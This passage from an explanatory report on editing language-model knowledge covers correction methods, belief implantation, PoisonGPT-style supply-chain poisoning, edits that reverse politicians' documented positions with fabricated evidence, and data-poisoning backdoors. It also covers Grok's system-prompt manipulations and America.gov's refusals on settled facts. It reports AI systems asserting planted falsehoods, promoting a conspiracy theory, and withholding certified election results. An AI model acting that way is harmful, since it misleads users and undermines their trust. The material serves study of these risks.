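A company that kept its model current by editing would have to correct it again and again. Yang and colleagues simulated this by making 1,000 corrections to the same model, one after another. The table gives their results for Llama 2, in per cent:

| Method | Success of a single edit, usual scoring | Success of a single edit, realistic scoring | Success after 1,000 edits, realistic scoring | Unrelated answers preserved after 1,000 edits |
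|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 61.1 | 53.1 | 7.2 |
| MEND | 94.2 | 33.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ROME | 95.5 | 58.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| MEMIT | 92.9 | 55.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GRACE | 98.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 100.0 |
| WISE | 99.8 | 21.6 | 19.5 | 18.4 |

FT-M kept about half of its corrections but destroyed most of the model's other knowledge. GRACE preserved that knowledge because it doesn't change the original weights, but it corrected almost nothing. The test didn't include AlphaEdit, which lasts longer than ROME and MEMIT.

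In a smaller experiment, Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to make 100 corrections to Llama 3 in five batches. The first batch initially worked well, but its success rate fell sharply as they added the others, and each new batch was less successful than the one before. MEMIT did best when it received all 1,000 corrections at once, but no combination of method and batch size reached 30%.

In a long sequence of edits, new edits overwrite earlier ones, and the accumulated changes move the weights so far from their original values that the model stops working. How far the weights move depends heavily on the directions of the changes. A thousand updates of size 1 add up to a change of 1,000 if they all point the same way, but to about 32 (the square root of 1,000) if they are at right angles to one another.

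Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, found that several recent methods that survive long sequences, including UltraEdit and RLEdit, share a step that they call lifelong normalisation. For each edit, these methods take the layer's input and the gradient showing how its output should change, and join them into one list of numbers, z. They keep a running mean, m, and a running standard deviation, σ, for each position in the list, and use them to rescale every new edit:

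z̃ = (z − m) / σ

Suppose the first number has averaged 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and the second has averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. An edit with the values (12, 0.1) becomes (1, 1). Subtracting the mean removes what the edits have in common, which would otherwise shift the weights in the same direction with every edit. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the first number from outweighing the second. The method then calculates the change to the weights, with a penalty for large changes.

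Ma and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, normalisation makes successive updates increasingly close to orthogonal and limits their size. When they made 20,000 edits to a Llama 3 model with UltraEdit and RLEdit, both methods collapsed without the normalisation step. With it, the second half of the edits worked better after the first half than on a fresh model, because the early edits had provided good estimates of m and σ. Their own method, StableEdit, therefore starts with warm-up edits.

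The proof assumes that the typical gradient changes more and more slowly as editing continues. The researchers can't observe this directly, but their running estimates stabilized. This work makes collapse look like a solvable engineering problem. But Ma and colleagues define a good edit by efficacy, generality and specificity, not by whether the model reasons from the new fact.

### How deeply a correction takes hold

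Slocum and colleagues tested for that kind of reasoning. They tried to implant 24 false claims in a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights. The claims ranged from the plausible (Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025) to the absurd (gravity follows an inverse cube law). They tried three methods on each claim: the most effective of 20 persuasive system prompts, AlphaEdit, and synthetic-document fine-tuning, which they had used for the cake claim. Each claim came with a detailed background story, which they had to break into single sentences for AlphaEdit.

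AlphaEdit did badly on nearly everything. It often implanted one detail of a story without the rest, and giving it more versions of each sentence didn't reliably help. Only training on synthetic documents produced beliefs that usually survived a challenge. When the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles, its belief in the claims fell only slightly. Longer reasoning also made little difference to a Qwen model they had trained in the same way, which changed its position partway through its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer.

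Huang and colleagues found ROME and MEMIT edits fairly robust on two of their three models, even when they told the model up to ten times that its answer was wrong. But each edit inserted a single true fact, and a bare objection is easier to withstand than the detailed counterarguments Slocum and colleagues used.

The researchers also trained a simple classifier to separate true statements from false ones using a smaller model's internal activity. The classifier could still detect most of the false claims they had implanted with documents, but it failed on the most plausible ones, including all the claims about events after the model's training data ended.

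That is encouraging for honest updates, which are usually plausible and often concern recent events. Correcting an old mistake may be harder. Hase and colleagues cite earlier research in which inserting a falsehood into a model was easier than correcting an existing error.

Synthetic documents cost more than a ROME edit, but not much by a company's standards. Slocum and colleagues spent about $80 to generate 40,000 of them for one claim, or $16 with a cheaper model, excluding the cost of fine-tuning. As a side effect, the trained models brought up the subject of an implanted claim somewhat more often than the original model did, despite the researchers' precautions.

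Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to avoid a separate round of training for every fact. They trained one Qwen model on documents about thousands of false facts, putting each document's fact in a labelled slot before the text. They could then write a fact the model had never seen into the same slot in its system prompt. With 10,000 training facts, the model treated a new fact as its own knowledge in 86% of responses to simple questions, compared with 9% for the original model. It gave way to a persistent user more often than a model trained on that one fact, but it remained better at telling real things from invented ones.

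If this worked as well for true facts, a company could correct its model by changing one line of text. But Sutradhar and Roger count a response as a failure if the model mentions that the fact came from its prompt. Someone correcting an error would usually want the model to say so, since a user who knows where an answer came from can check it.

### Stopping a model from inventing software packages

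Editing has had more success with a narrower problem. Programmers often ask models which software packages to install, and models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. For example, a Llama model suggested several tools for working with weather data, including a nonexistent package called "pyeawr". An attacker can register an invented name like this and fill the package with malicious code.

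Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, identified the weight matrices that most affected a model's preference for invented package names over real ones. They then trained small add-ons to those matrices. The training raised the probability of real names, lowered the probability of invented ones, and penalised other changes in the model's output. The add-ons averaged 731 kilobytes, about 1/20,000 the size of a fully fine-tuned model.

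The researchers tested edits on three open models. When they asked for package recommendations, the share of invented packages fell by 79.9% on the prompts they had used for the edits and by 65.4% on new ones. The share fell less on other tasks, by 34.0% in installation advice and 12.8% in code. Some competing methods also reduced the number of invented names, but partly by making the model recommend fewer packages.

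This edit is closer to a small fine-tune than to ROME. It changes a general tendency of the model instead of replacing one fact with another, so few of its other beliefs need to change as a result, and anyone can check the results against a public list of packages. But that list keeps changing. An attacker could register one of the remaining invented names, and the edited model could not determine whether the new package was safe.

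### Editing, retrieval or retraining

For most factual corrections, supplying the right information as text works better than editing the weights. In Huang and colleagues' tests, putting the fact in the prompt beat every weight edit on direct questions, and it was the only method that clearly helped when the questions were reworded. But it was also among the methods whose corrections were easiest to talk the model out of. Those tests gave the model the correct fact in advance, whereas a service that uses retrieval has to search when needed, find a good source and pick out the relevant passage. If it doesn't search, the user gets the old answer, which is probably what happened when ChatGPT denied the raid on Venezuela. Liu and colleagues add that retrieval makes a system slower and more complicated.

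Retraining gives the model many documents that use a fact in different ways, which is also why synthetic documents are effective. It is the most promising way to make a correction last, but it is slow and expensive, and the new version may get other questions wrong. A company could reasonably put an urgent correction in the prompt or search sources, then include it in the next round of training. Weight edits make more sense when nobody can supply extra text, as with a downloaded model that runs offline, or when the error is a tendency, such as inventing package names.

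The deployed services described earlier follow this pattern. OpenAI used retrieval for election results, and Anthropic used Claude's system prompt for recent events. Neither company is known to have used a fact edit in these cases. But these are only the cases that became public, and outsiders would be less likely to notice a fact edit.

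## Using fact edits to spread false claims or a chosen opinion

In July 2023 Mithril Security published a language model edited to name Yuri Gagarin, the first human in space, as the first person on the moon instead of Neil Armstrong. *PoisonGPT*, by Huynh and Hardouin, explains how they used ROME to replace this one fact in the open model GPT-J. They uploaded the result to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, which is one letter short of EleutherAI, the research group that developed GPT-J. In the scenario they describe, a school downloads the wrong copy, builds a history chatbot on it and passes the false answer on to its students.

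Huynh and Hardouin argued that a platform would struggle to catch such a model by testing it before publication. On ToxiGen, a benchmark of toxic language, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1%. But ToxiGen doesn't test knowledge of spaceflight, so the score might have barely changed even if the edit had damaged many related facts. They gave no figures for how often the model still gave the false answer when the question was reworded. ROME edits don't work in reverse, and theirs started from the phrase "first man who landed on the moon", so a question about what Armstrong did in 1969 may still have produced the right answer.

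Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) reports Hugging Face's reply. Brigitte Tousignant, its head of communications, said Mithril's framing served "as an advertisement for their company". Mithril was about to launch a tool for certifying the data and code behind a model. Tousignant argued that the exercise really showed how little users can find out about training data, and that Hugging Face's existing procedures would limit the reach of a bad model. But Tousignant agreed that current ways of examining models can miss critical behaviour.

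Hugging Face disabled the model after just over 40 downloads. Daniel Huynh, Mithril's chief executive, told Vice that the people who downloaded it probably knew about the edit and wanted to study it, and that it was "highly unlikely" anyone had left the h out of "EleutherAI" by accident. The model's page had warned that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but it didn't mention the false answer. Only EleutherAI's administrators can upload a model under the correct name.

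The stunt proved only that an outsider with a free copy of a model could change one fact and publish the result. Hugging Face did not remove the edited model until Mithril had announced what it was, but nobody is known to have been fooled.

### What one false sentence can do

*Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea more thoroughly, on five open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Some of the false claims were about everyday subjects ("Vaccines contain microchips"). Others used specialist vocabulary, such as "Osteoblasts impede myelination" (bone-building cells hinder the insulation of nerves). The researchers asked the models about each claim directly, then reworded the question, and then used a different name for the subject, as in "What do immunizations contain?"

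They used three methods: ROME, light fine-tuning of one layer, and a prompt containing the claim. The table shows the percentage of the time Llama 3 gave the false answer after the edits. Before them, it did so at most 2% of the time.

| Method | Everyday claim, direct question | Everyday claim, different name | Specialist claim, direct question | Specialist claim, different name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
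| ROME | 90 | 72 | 52 | 29 |
| One-layer fine-tuning | 88 | 86 | 67 | 62 |
| Claim in the prompt | 76 | 66 | 60 | 33 |

Everyday falsehoods were clearly easier to plant than specialist ones in Llama 3, but results for the other models were mixed. Everyday claims did better in nine of the 15 combinations of model and method when the question was direct, and in all 15 when it used a different name for the subject. This is probably because the training data contained far more about vaccines than about osteoblasts, so the models connected the subject with more words. A well-known rumour therefore carries over to other wordings more readily than an obscure falsehood, though users are also more likely to recognise it. Success also varied greatly between models. One-layer fine-tuning planted 88% of the everyday claims in Llama 3 but only 29% in an early Mistral model.

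Chen and colleagues also planted prejudiced sentences, such as "Poor performer in math is female". They then told the model that a girl and a boy had joined a maths class and asked for the gender of the poor performer. The right answer is that it's impossible to know. On gender questions like this, Llama 3 gave the prejudiced answer 44% of the time before a ROME edit and 92% afterwards. Planting a single sentence about gender also raised the model's bias scores on questions about race, religion and sexual orientation.

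The apparent spread of bias to other subjects may come from the scoring, which counted answers such as "unknown" as unbiased and any definite choice as biased. An edit that made the model more likely to pick one of two people, whoever they were, would raise every score without making the model more hostile to any group. Such an edit would still do harm in a product that screens job applicants, and the person who made it might not have intended that harm.

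To measure how noticeable an edit was, the researchers ran general tests on Llama 3. After a ROME edit that planted a false claim, its accuracy fell from 62.4% to 61.1% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and from 35.8% to 35.2% on NaturalQuestions, which uses real search queries. After edits that corrected errors, accuracy on the two tests was 59.9% and 35.9%. Nobody can tell from such scores whether an edit planted a false claim or corrected an error, because both kinds of edit use the same method and differ only in content.

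### Reversing a politician's position

Someone who wanted to influence an election would gain more from changing how a model describes the candidates than from a story about microchips. *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (Cao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies "factual opinions", its term for the documented positions of public figures. For example, Joe Biden's support for prioritising green energy is an opinion, but anyone can check the record to confirm that he holds it.

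The researchers took positions from OnTheIssues, a website that infers them from speeches, votes and policy decisions. They kept only those that Llama 3.1 and Mistral, in versions with 7 or 8 billion weights, could already recall. The final set had 2,178 positions held by 261 US figures on 19 types of issue. Each edit was meant to make the model state the opposite of the figure's actual position.

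Models normally give reasons when they describe a politician's views, so Cao and colleagues scored the answers from 0 to 2. An answer got 0 if it failed to state the false position, 1 if it stated the position without suitable evidence, and 2 if it backed the position up consistently. GPT-4.1 scored the answers, and human checks largely agreed with its scores.

None of the eight existing methods worked well. The three that steer a model's internal activity without changing its weights mostly failed. ROME and most of the fine-tuning methods scored around 1. After one ROME edit, Mistral produced the claim that Kamala Harris supports an absolute right to gun ownership, followed by text that called this "a bit misleading" and described a bill to ban assault weapons.

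Cao and colleagues then made edits that planted supporting evidence along with the false position. The results for Llama 3.1 were:

| Measure | Unedited | ROME | ROME with planted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| False position, direct question (0–2) | 0.04 | 0.99 | 1.64 |
| False position, after a user objects (0–2) | 0.02 | 0.91 | 1.21 |
| False position chosen after reviewing the evidence (%) | 1.7 | 33.0 | 73.1 |
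| Same person's other positions preserved (0–2) | 1.73 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Other people's positions on the same issue preserved (0–2) | 1.74 | 0.75 | 1.46 |

With planted evidence, the model answered that Harris opposes higher taxes on the wealthy. It cited CNN and a website called KamalaFacts.com, and quoted promises from a 2016 Harris presidential campaign that never took place. Users would soon find the fraud if they checked, but otherwise they would see a confident answer with named sources. Asking a model to review the evidence before it answers is a sensible precaution. This defeated most of the plain ROME edits, but far fewer of the edits that came with their own evidence.

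The weakness of these edits is that they damage other answers. Reversing one of a person's positions ruined most of what the model had known about that person's other positions, so a user who asked about a second issue would probably get a wrong or useless answer. General tests did not reveal this damage. Llama 3.1 scored 84.0% on a set of maths problems both before and after the edits with planted evidence. Cao and colleagues suggest that the damage could help people detect an edit.

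This experiment comes closer than the others to controlling a narrative, but each edit reversed only one position. Changing a politician's whole image would take many consistent edits. The researchers didn't try this, and they expect it to be harder.

### How far a planted claim travels

A false claim does more harm if the model also draws conclusions from it. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this, using questions that require several facts. For example, if an edit changes a person's nationality, the model's answer to "Who is the head of state of this person's country?" should change too.

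The researchers edited Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen models of 7 or 8 billion weights. When they asked about the planted claims directly, ROME and MEMIT succeeded 86 to 100% of the time. On questions that required several facts, the models gave the answer that followed from the false claim 16 to 24% of the time. They had given those answers 15 to 22% of the time before the edits, so the edits added about five percentage points at most. Weight edits have little effect on questions that combine the edited fact with others, which makes them poor corrections but also limits the harm they can do.

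Models reached false conclusions more often when the claims were supplied as text. With the best of the methods designed for such questions, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 reached the false conclusion about 70% of the time, compared with 63% for the older GPT-3.5. Stronger models are better at using the information they are given, including false information. But this kind of edit requires control over what the model reads, which a stranger who uploads altered weights doesn't have. It also works less well when many claims are planted at once. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate fell from 70% with one planted claim to 46% with the full set.

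Mao and colleagues found that edits resembling real changes in the world, such as a new office-holder, carried over better to multi-step questions than edits that contradicted established facts. With ROME on Llama 3, the first kind scored 46% and the second 21%. Mao and colleagues attribute the gap to plausibility, which fits Slocum and colleagues' findings on implanted beliefs. However, easier questions may explain part of the gap, because 76% of the questions about the first kind needed only two steps, compared with 38% for the second.

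As in the study of politicians, the edits did damage that general tests hardly registered. ROME preserved only 42% of the answers that should have stayed the same on Llama 3, while the model's scores on general tests fell by little more than one point. (The scores that Mao and colleagues report after biased edits match those of Chen and colleagues to the last decimal place, so they don't amount to independent confirmation.)

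Planted claims can also pass from one model to another. Youssef and colleagues describe an experiment in which edited models talked with unedited ones. The false claims spread more as the conversations continued, and lasted longer when the unedited models could look up old chats. The experimenters had also trained the edited models to be more persuasive, so the edits may not account for all the spread.

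### The argument that editing is a serious risk

Youssef and colleagues conclude that fact editing poses a serious safety risk. They cite how little computing power edits take, researchers' experiments in misuse, and the lack of checks on uploaded models. Someone could publish a model that really is better at summarising news and hide a few political edits in it. This is a more convincing threat than Mithril's use of a misspelled name, because people would have a good reason to choose the model.

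Finally, they argue that hardly anyone is looking for edits. Models are known to make mistakes, so users who notice a false answer tend to assume it is an ordinary error rather than an edit. Governments have mostly focused on the risks of training, although the EU's AI Act requires measures against deliberate tampering with certain systems.

Youssef and colleagues also rate how exposed different groups are:

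| Group | Vulnerability | Likelihood of attack | Impact | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers who train models | Low | High | High | They have expert staff, but strangers can alter and republish their open models |
| People who fine-tune models for a particular field | Low | High | Medium | They usually start from trusted models, but attackers may prefer specialised ones |
| People who run open-weight models for their own work | Medium | High | Medium | They may pick a specialised model from an unreliable publisher |
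| People who read text that others produced with a model | High | High | Medium | They may not know that a model was involved |

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and rating the likelihood "high" in every row doesn't help anyone set priorities. The last row is the most useful. If a journalist writes with an edited model, the false claim could reach millions of readers who never chose the model and can't examine it. People who ask ChatGPT a question fit none of the table's groups, because the direct users that Youssef and colleagues have in mind prefer open-weight models.

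### Objections

Long sequences of edits ruin models with most methods, which makes the models useless for deceiving people. But a propagandist may need only one edit, and one edit leaves a model's general abilities almost intact. There are exceptions, since some single ROME edits have made a model collapse. Youssef and colleagues reply that revised versions of ROME avoid these collapses and that other types of method seem free of the problem. Their second claim looks too optimistic, given that MEND collapsed in later tests.

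The objection still has some force, because Cao and colleagues and Mao and colleagues found that edits can damage a model's answers to related questions. An edited model could pass every standard benchmark and still fail a short conversation with someone who knows the subject. A patient government or political campaign would probably do better to fine-tune a model on invented documents, as Slocum and colleagues did, since the resulting beliefs hold up better under questioning.

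Another objection is that few people use downloaded models. Most use hosted models such as ChatGPT and Claude, and PoisonGPT was downloaded only about 40 times. Youssef and colleagues answer that journalists and organisations with private data often prefer models they can run themselves. Download counts also understate the audience, because a company can download a model once and build a product on it for thousands of people.

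They add that an employee with access to the weights could edit a commercial model. This seems more serious than a stranger uploading an edited model, since a change to a popular hosted model would reach far more people. But people who control a chatbot can also change its answers by rewriting its instructions, as the cases of Grok and America.gov suggest. A weight edit would appeal mainly to an insider who wanted to leave no incriminating text behind.

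The last objection is that the risk isn't new. Models produced bias and falsehoods before anyone edited them, and attackers can tamper with them in other ways. Davies and Gal (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, report that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. The number was the same for a model with 600 million weights and one with 13 billion. Youssef and colleagues reply that edits can be more targeted, and that methods of finding bias and misinformation often rely on systematic patterns, which one altered fact may not produce.

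Their reply is right about precision. A backdoor also differs from a false belief, so the figure of 250 documents is weak evidence of how many it would take to change what a model asserts about an event. Someone who poisons training data has to act before training and hope that the developer collects the documents, while an editor can wait until a model is popular, change one answer, and check that the edit worked before publishing.

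### Whether anyone has done it

MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels of evidence for a technique: "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. The July 2026 edition (MITRE ATLAS, 2026) rates the poisoning of a model's weights, including changes to particular facts, as demonstrated, and malware hidden in model files as realized. The evidence that attackers have tampered with models in real incidents therefore concerns malicious code rather than false answers.

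The catalogue's examples of planted facts come from researchers. PromptRiskDB's *PoisonGPT*, a copy of the ATLAS record, lists Mithril's demonstration as an exercise. Another copied record, PromptRiskDB's *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face*, describes a researcher who registered an account in a company's name. Employees thought the account was real and uploaded private models to it, which the researcher could then alter. Separately, the researcher showed that a public editing library could plant false facts in a Llama 2 model. The fake account went further than PoisonGPT because it fooled real employees, but the record mentions harm from false answers only as a possibility.

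Nobody appears to have publicly documented a case of someone covertly editing a fact into a model's weights and using it to mislead the public. Chen and colleagues suspect that people have already misused editing methods on open models, but they give no example. The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Security software can scan a model file for malware, but a person misled by a fact edit sees one wrong answer and has no particular reason to suspect it was planted.

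## Changing a chatbot's answers through its instructions

People have changed a chatbot's political answers by changing its instructions, but nobody is known to have misled the public with a fact edit. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, blamed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok for three episodes in 2025. In September 2026 the US government's chatbot, America.gov, gave accurate answers about the 2020 election and then began refusing to answer. Nobody has publicly explained the change, but new instructions or a filter are a far more likely cause than an edit to the weights, because the refusals began within hours of the launch and came and went over two days.

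### Grok in February and May 2025

Grok answers questions on its own website and on X, Musk's social network, where users tag it in a post and its replies are public. In early 2025 it was naming Musk and Donald Trump among the leading sources of misinformation on X. In February an xAI employee added an instruction to ignore sources that accused the two men of spreading misinformation. Users found the instruction by getting Grok to display its prompt.

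In a reply quoted by Willison, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said the employee thought the change would help and had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He added that xAI chose not to hide its prompts because users should be able to see what the company asks Grok to do. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI also pointed out that the employee used to work at OpenAI. The company removed the instruction but did not yet publish a history of its prompts. Later accounts disagree about the year, with heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) both placing the episode in February 2024.

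The next change, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, was much easier to notice. Somebody altered the prompt of Grok's account on X, and Grok began to bring up the far-right conspiracy theory of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, such as how often HBO had renamed its streaming service, what a baseball player earned, and what was in a picture of a dog. When users complained, Grok apologised and often returned to the subject. The behaviour lasted several hours. Aric Toler, a *New York Times* reporter, was the first to document it, and CNBC and Gizmodo confirmed it.

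xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in violation of company policy. Whoever made the change had got around the existing review process. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the company did not say what had happened to the people involved. heise adds that it did not explain how someone could gain such access without anyone noticing at first.

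xAI made three promises. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share files along with their history, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review. And it would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

Much of what the public knows about the wording of the May instruction comes from Grok. In one reply, Grok said it had been instructed to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real" and to reflect this view even in answers to unrelated questions. But *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* warns that Grok is not a reliable source for this, because language models make things up. When CNBC asked Grok whether anyone had programmed it to promote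 the theory, it said no. The first account fits Grok's behaviour better, but a model could produce a plausible instruction by guessing from its own earlier replies.

On 15 May Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, attributing it to "mainstream" sources that might have manipulated it for political reasons. The Decoder suggests that this was a side effect of the same prompt, which reportedly also instructed Grok to be sceptical of mainstream narratives. xAI had not confirmed this. If so, an instruction meant for one subject changed the answers on another, which is the same specificity problem that fact edits can have. By 21 May Grok was using mainstream academic sources for both subjects.

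### Whether publishing the prompts helped

xAI did publish its prompts, and journalists read them differently. heise found mostly technical instructions and no evidence of an attempt to influence the content of answers. techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* drew attention to a line telling Grok that it is "extremely skeptical". That line mentions no political subject, but it could still affect answers on many of them. A reader looking only for named people or events would miss it.

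In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on X. xAI blamed a system prompt that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison could not find this line in the history of the published prompts. xAI was updating the published files by hand. Willison called this inadequate and recommended that the public copy update automatically whenever the company deploys a new prompt.

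Two months after xAI promised to publish its prompts, the published version lacked a line that the company blamed for a serious failure. The episode also casts doubt on its promises of review and monitoring. Outsiders cannot tell whether a reviewer approved the line or somebody avoided the review again. The monitoring team, if it was working by then, did not prevent the posts.

The published prompts were more useful for tracking how xAI fixed problems. Later that month xAI changed them because Grok 4, its newest model, had been saying its surname was Hitler. Willison (2025) could read the new instruction, which told Grok not to trust sources on the web or X about its own identity, and see that xAI later added the words "even when asked". The *New York Times* also used the old prompts to recreate past versions of Grok.

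By November 2025, according to the later edition of Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), the collection covered Grok 3, Grok 4, the account on X, a feature that explains posts, and the text that xAI puts before requests from paying software developers. The list does not mention Grok 4 Heavy, a version for subscribers paying $300 a month, which in July would not reveal its prompt. It also doesn't show whether the files matched the prompts in use. Only xAI can confirm that, though outsiders can see when a file changes on GitHub.

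Most of xAI's competitors published less. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed no system prompts for their leading models, and in November it found the same for three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Grok's failures are well known partly because it replies in public and xAI made its prompts unusually easy to read. A similar change to a chatbot that replies in private could go unnoticed, so the lack of known cases elsewhere is weak evidence that there have been none.

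### America.gov

President Trump launched America.gov on the morning of 29 September 2026 as a single entry point for federal services. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs it, and the White House's National Design Studio built it. FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together* (2026) reports that Joe Gebbia, the US chief design officer, told CNBC the site uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Stan reported that Google confirmed its role. It is not publicly known which model answers which questions.

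At the launch, Gebbia described the service as "trained specifically on one official source of truth: The United States Government". He was probably using "trained" loosely. Gemini and Grok are general commercial models, and Gebbia also said that updates to government websites would be available to the chatbot immediately, which is possible with retrieval but not with training. The site draws on about 29,000 government websites.

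These sources contradicted many of Trump's claims. Trump had said that "tens of thousands" of farms and ranches went bankrupt under Joe Biden, but the chatbot answered that there were 139 farm bankruptcies in 2023 under the relevant chapter of the law. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, concluded that the chatbot's answers on the first day were generally based on evidence, even when they contradicted the administration. These details are from an AFP report in The Straits Times, *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

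When the Associated Press asked about fraud in the 2020 election, the chatbot replied that official sources "do not show that widespread fraud changed the 2020 presidential election outcome", and added that there had been isolated crimes, which the authorities had prosecuted. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports that the chatbot's answers began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch event. Asked about the election again, the chatbot replied that it couldn't answer "political questions". It gave the same response when asked whether Congress had impeached Trump and whether a court had convicted him of felonies.

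Other journalists tested it over the next day and a half. Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, tracked its answers about grocery prices. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, compared answers with colleagues at Axios in different parts of the country. Daniel Dale, a fact-checker at CNN, repeated questions from the day before, according to Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026).

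| Time | Question | Reply | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September, morning | Have grocery prices fallen sharply? | No, with official price data | Legum |
| 29 September, during the launch event | Did fraud change the 2020 result? | First a direct answer, then a refusal to answer "political questions" | Weissert |
| 29 September, afternoon | Grocery prices again | Refused | Legum |
| 29 September, evening | Similar questions about Trump's claims | Answered | Legum |
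| 30 September, about 9:15 a.m. | Who won in 2020? | Refused as "political commentary, including election results" | Lotz |
| 30 September, from Arkansas | Who won in 2020? | Biden, by 306 electoral votes to 232 | Lotz |
| 30 September | Did Trump inherit the worst inflation in history? | Refused | Raw Story |
| 30 September | Did the US have its worst inflation ever under Biden? | No, with official price data | The Straits Times |
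| 30 September, shortly before 5 p.m. | The 2020 winner, the Capitol attack and Barack Obama's birthplace | Answered | Lotz |

### What is known about the change

The White House told Axios that America.gov "will continue to be updated" to provide the most accurate and reliable federal information. It emailed CNN a similar, unsigned statement. The White House did not confirm or deny in either statement that anyone had changed the chatbot to stop these answers. The GSA did not immediately answer Axios's request about the limits it had placed on the service. When Axios asked the chatbot, it replied, "I cannot share or reconstruct internal instructions."

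Dale wrote that the administration "appears to have changed" the chatbot. Legum stated as fact that the administration had made it less useful, and the headline of Weissert's article blames the White House. But none of these reports names who ordered a change, quotes an altered instruction or shows that anyone changed the prompt. No later report appears to have settled the question.

David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the Office of Personnel Management, gave Axios some innocent explanations. A question about an election may be near the model's cutoff for what is too political, so whether it answers could vary by chance. Gemini and Grok may also handle the same question differently. Replies may also be cached, meaning stored and reused.

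Caching explains less than the other two. America.gov's privacy notice says the site may store replies for up to two hours, filed under a code calculated from the text of the question. Two people who typed the same question within that time could get the same reply, even if the instructions had changed in between. That might explain why some Axios staff got an answer while others got a refusal, but it cannot explain the first refusal.

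Chance or differences between the models could produce a refusal at any time, but they don't explain as well why separate newsrooms got direct answers early on the first day and refusals to the same questions later. Most likely, somebody tightened the instructions or a filter during the launch and then adjusted them more than once. But the evidence is a few questions in varied wording. Nobody seems to have asked one question fifty times in the morning and fifty times in the afternoon, which could have ruled out chance.

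Even if the chatbot clearly answered fewer questions, that would not show who caused the change. The GSA, the National Design Studio, the White House, or a contractor could have changed the instructions, or Google or xAI could have changed a model or its safety filter. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, told Axios that the result could come from probability, but that the limits could also be aligning the output with "what the president or his party wants".

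### Asserting a falsehood and withdrawing an answer

Grok's unprompted false claim in May 2025 was worse for anyone who believed it than America.gov's refusal to give a true answer in September 2026, because someone who gets a refusal knows they have no answer and can look elsewhere. A refusal also doesn't mean that the model's belief has changed. On the morning that America.gov refused to tell Lotz who had won in 2020, it told a colleague that Biden had.

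A refusal can still mislead. By describing election results as "political commentary", America.gov treated a certified count as an opinion. The government had presented the site as its one source of truth, so a user could reasonably conclude that the government had no settled position on who won, even though the chatbot had said nothing false. The effect could grow in 2027, when people are due to start using the site to complete applications and enrol in programmes such as Medicare, and may have less reason to look elsewhere.

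Some refusals are reasonable, like the Meta chatbot's generic reply about the attempted assassination of Trump, which was breaking news. But the 2020 election result was not breaking news, and the chatbot asked about it had already answered correctly from official records. A service for passports and campsite bookings could also decline all political questions, as long as it did so evenly.

Testing whether the chatbot is even-handed would require asking it, at the same time and in similar wording, about facts that favour Trump and facts that embarrass him. The published tests can't show whether it is, because nearly all the questions had answers that Trump would dislike. The chatbot didn't refuse every such question, though. AFP found that it still rejected the claim about inflation under Biden.

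The February instruction to Grok was to ignore some of the evidence when answering questions about misinformation. A user would have seen an ordinary reply, with no refusal and perhaps no false sentence. This omission is harder to notice than a false claim or a refusal, because the user has to know which sources are missing.

The May change was easy to notice because Grok followed its instruction even in conversations about baseball and television. If it had promoted the theory only when someone asked about South African farmers, fewer people would have noticed, and those who did might have taken it for an ordinary mistake. The cases that become public are therefore probably clumsier than the ones that don't.

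### Why a prompt is easier to change than the weights

A prompt is text, so a person can change it without a graphics card or any knowledge of the model's layers. The change applies to new conversations as soon as the product uses the new text. A fact edit requires access to the weights and a test for damage, and the deployer must then load the new weights onto every server that runs the model.

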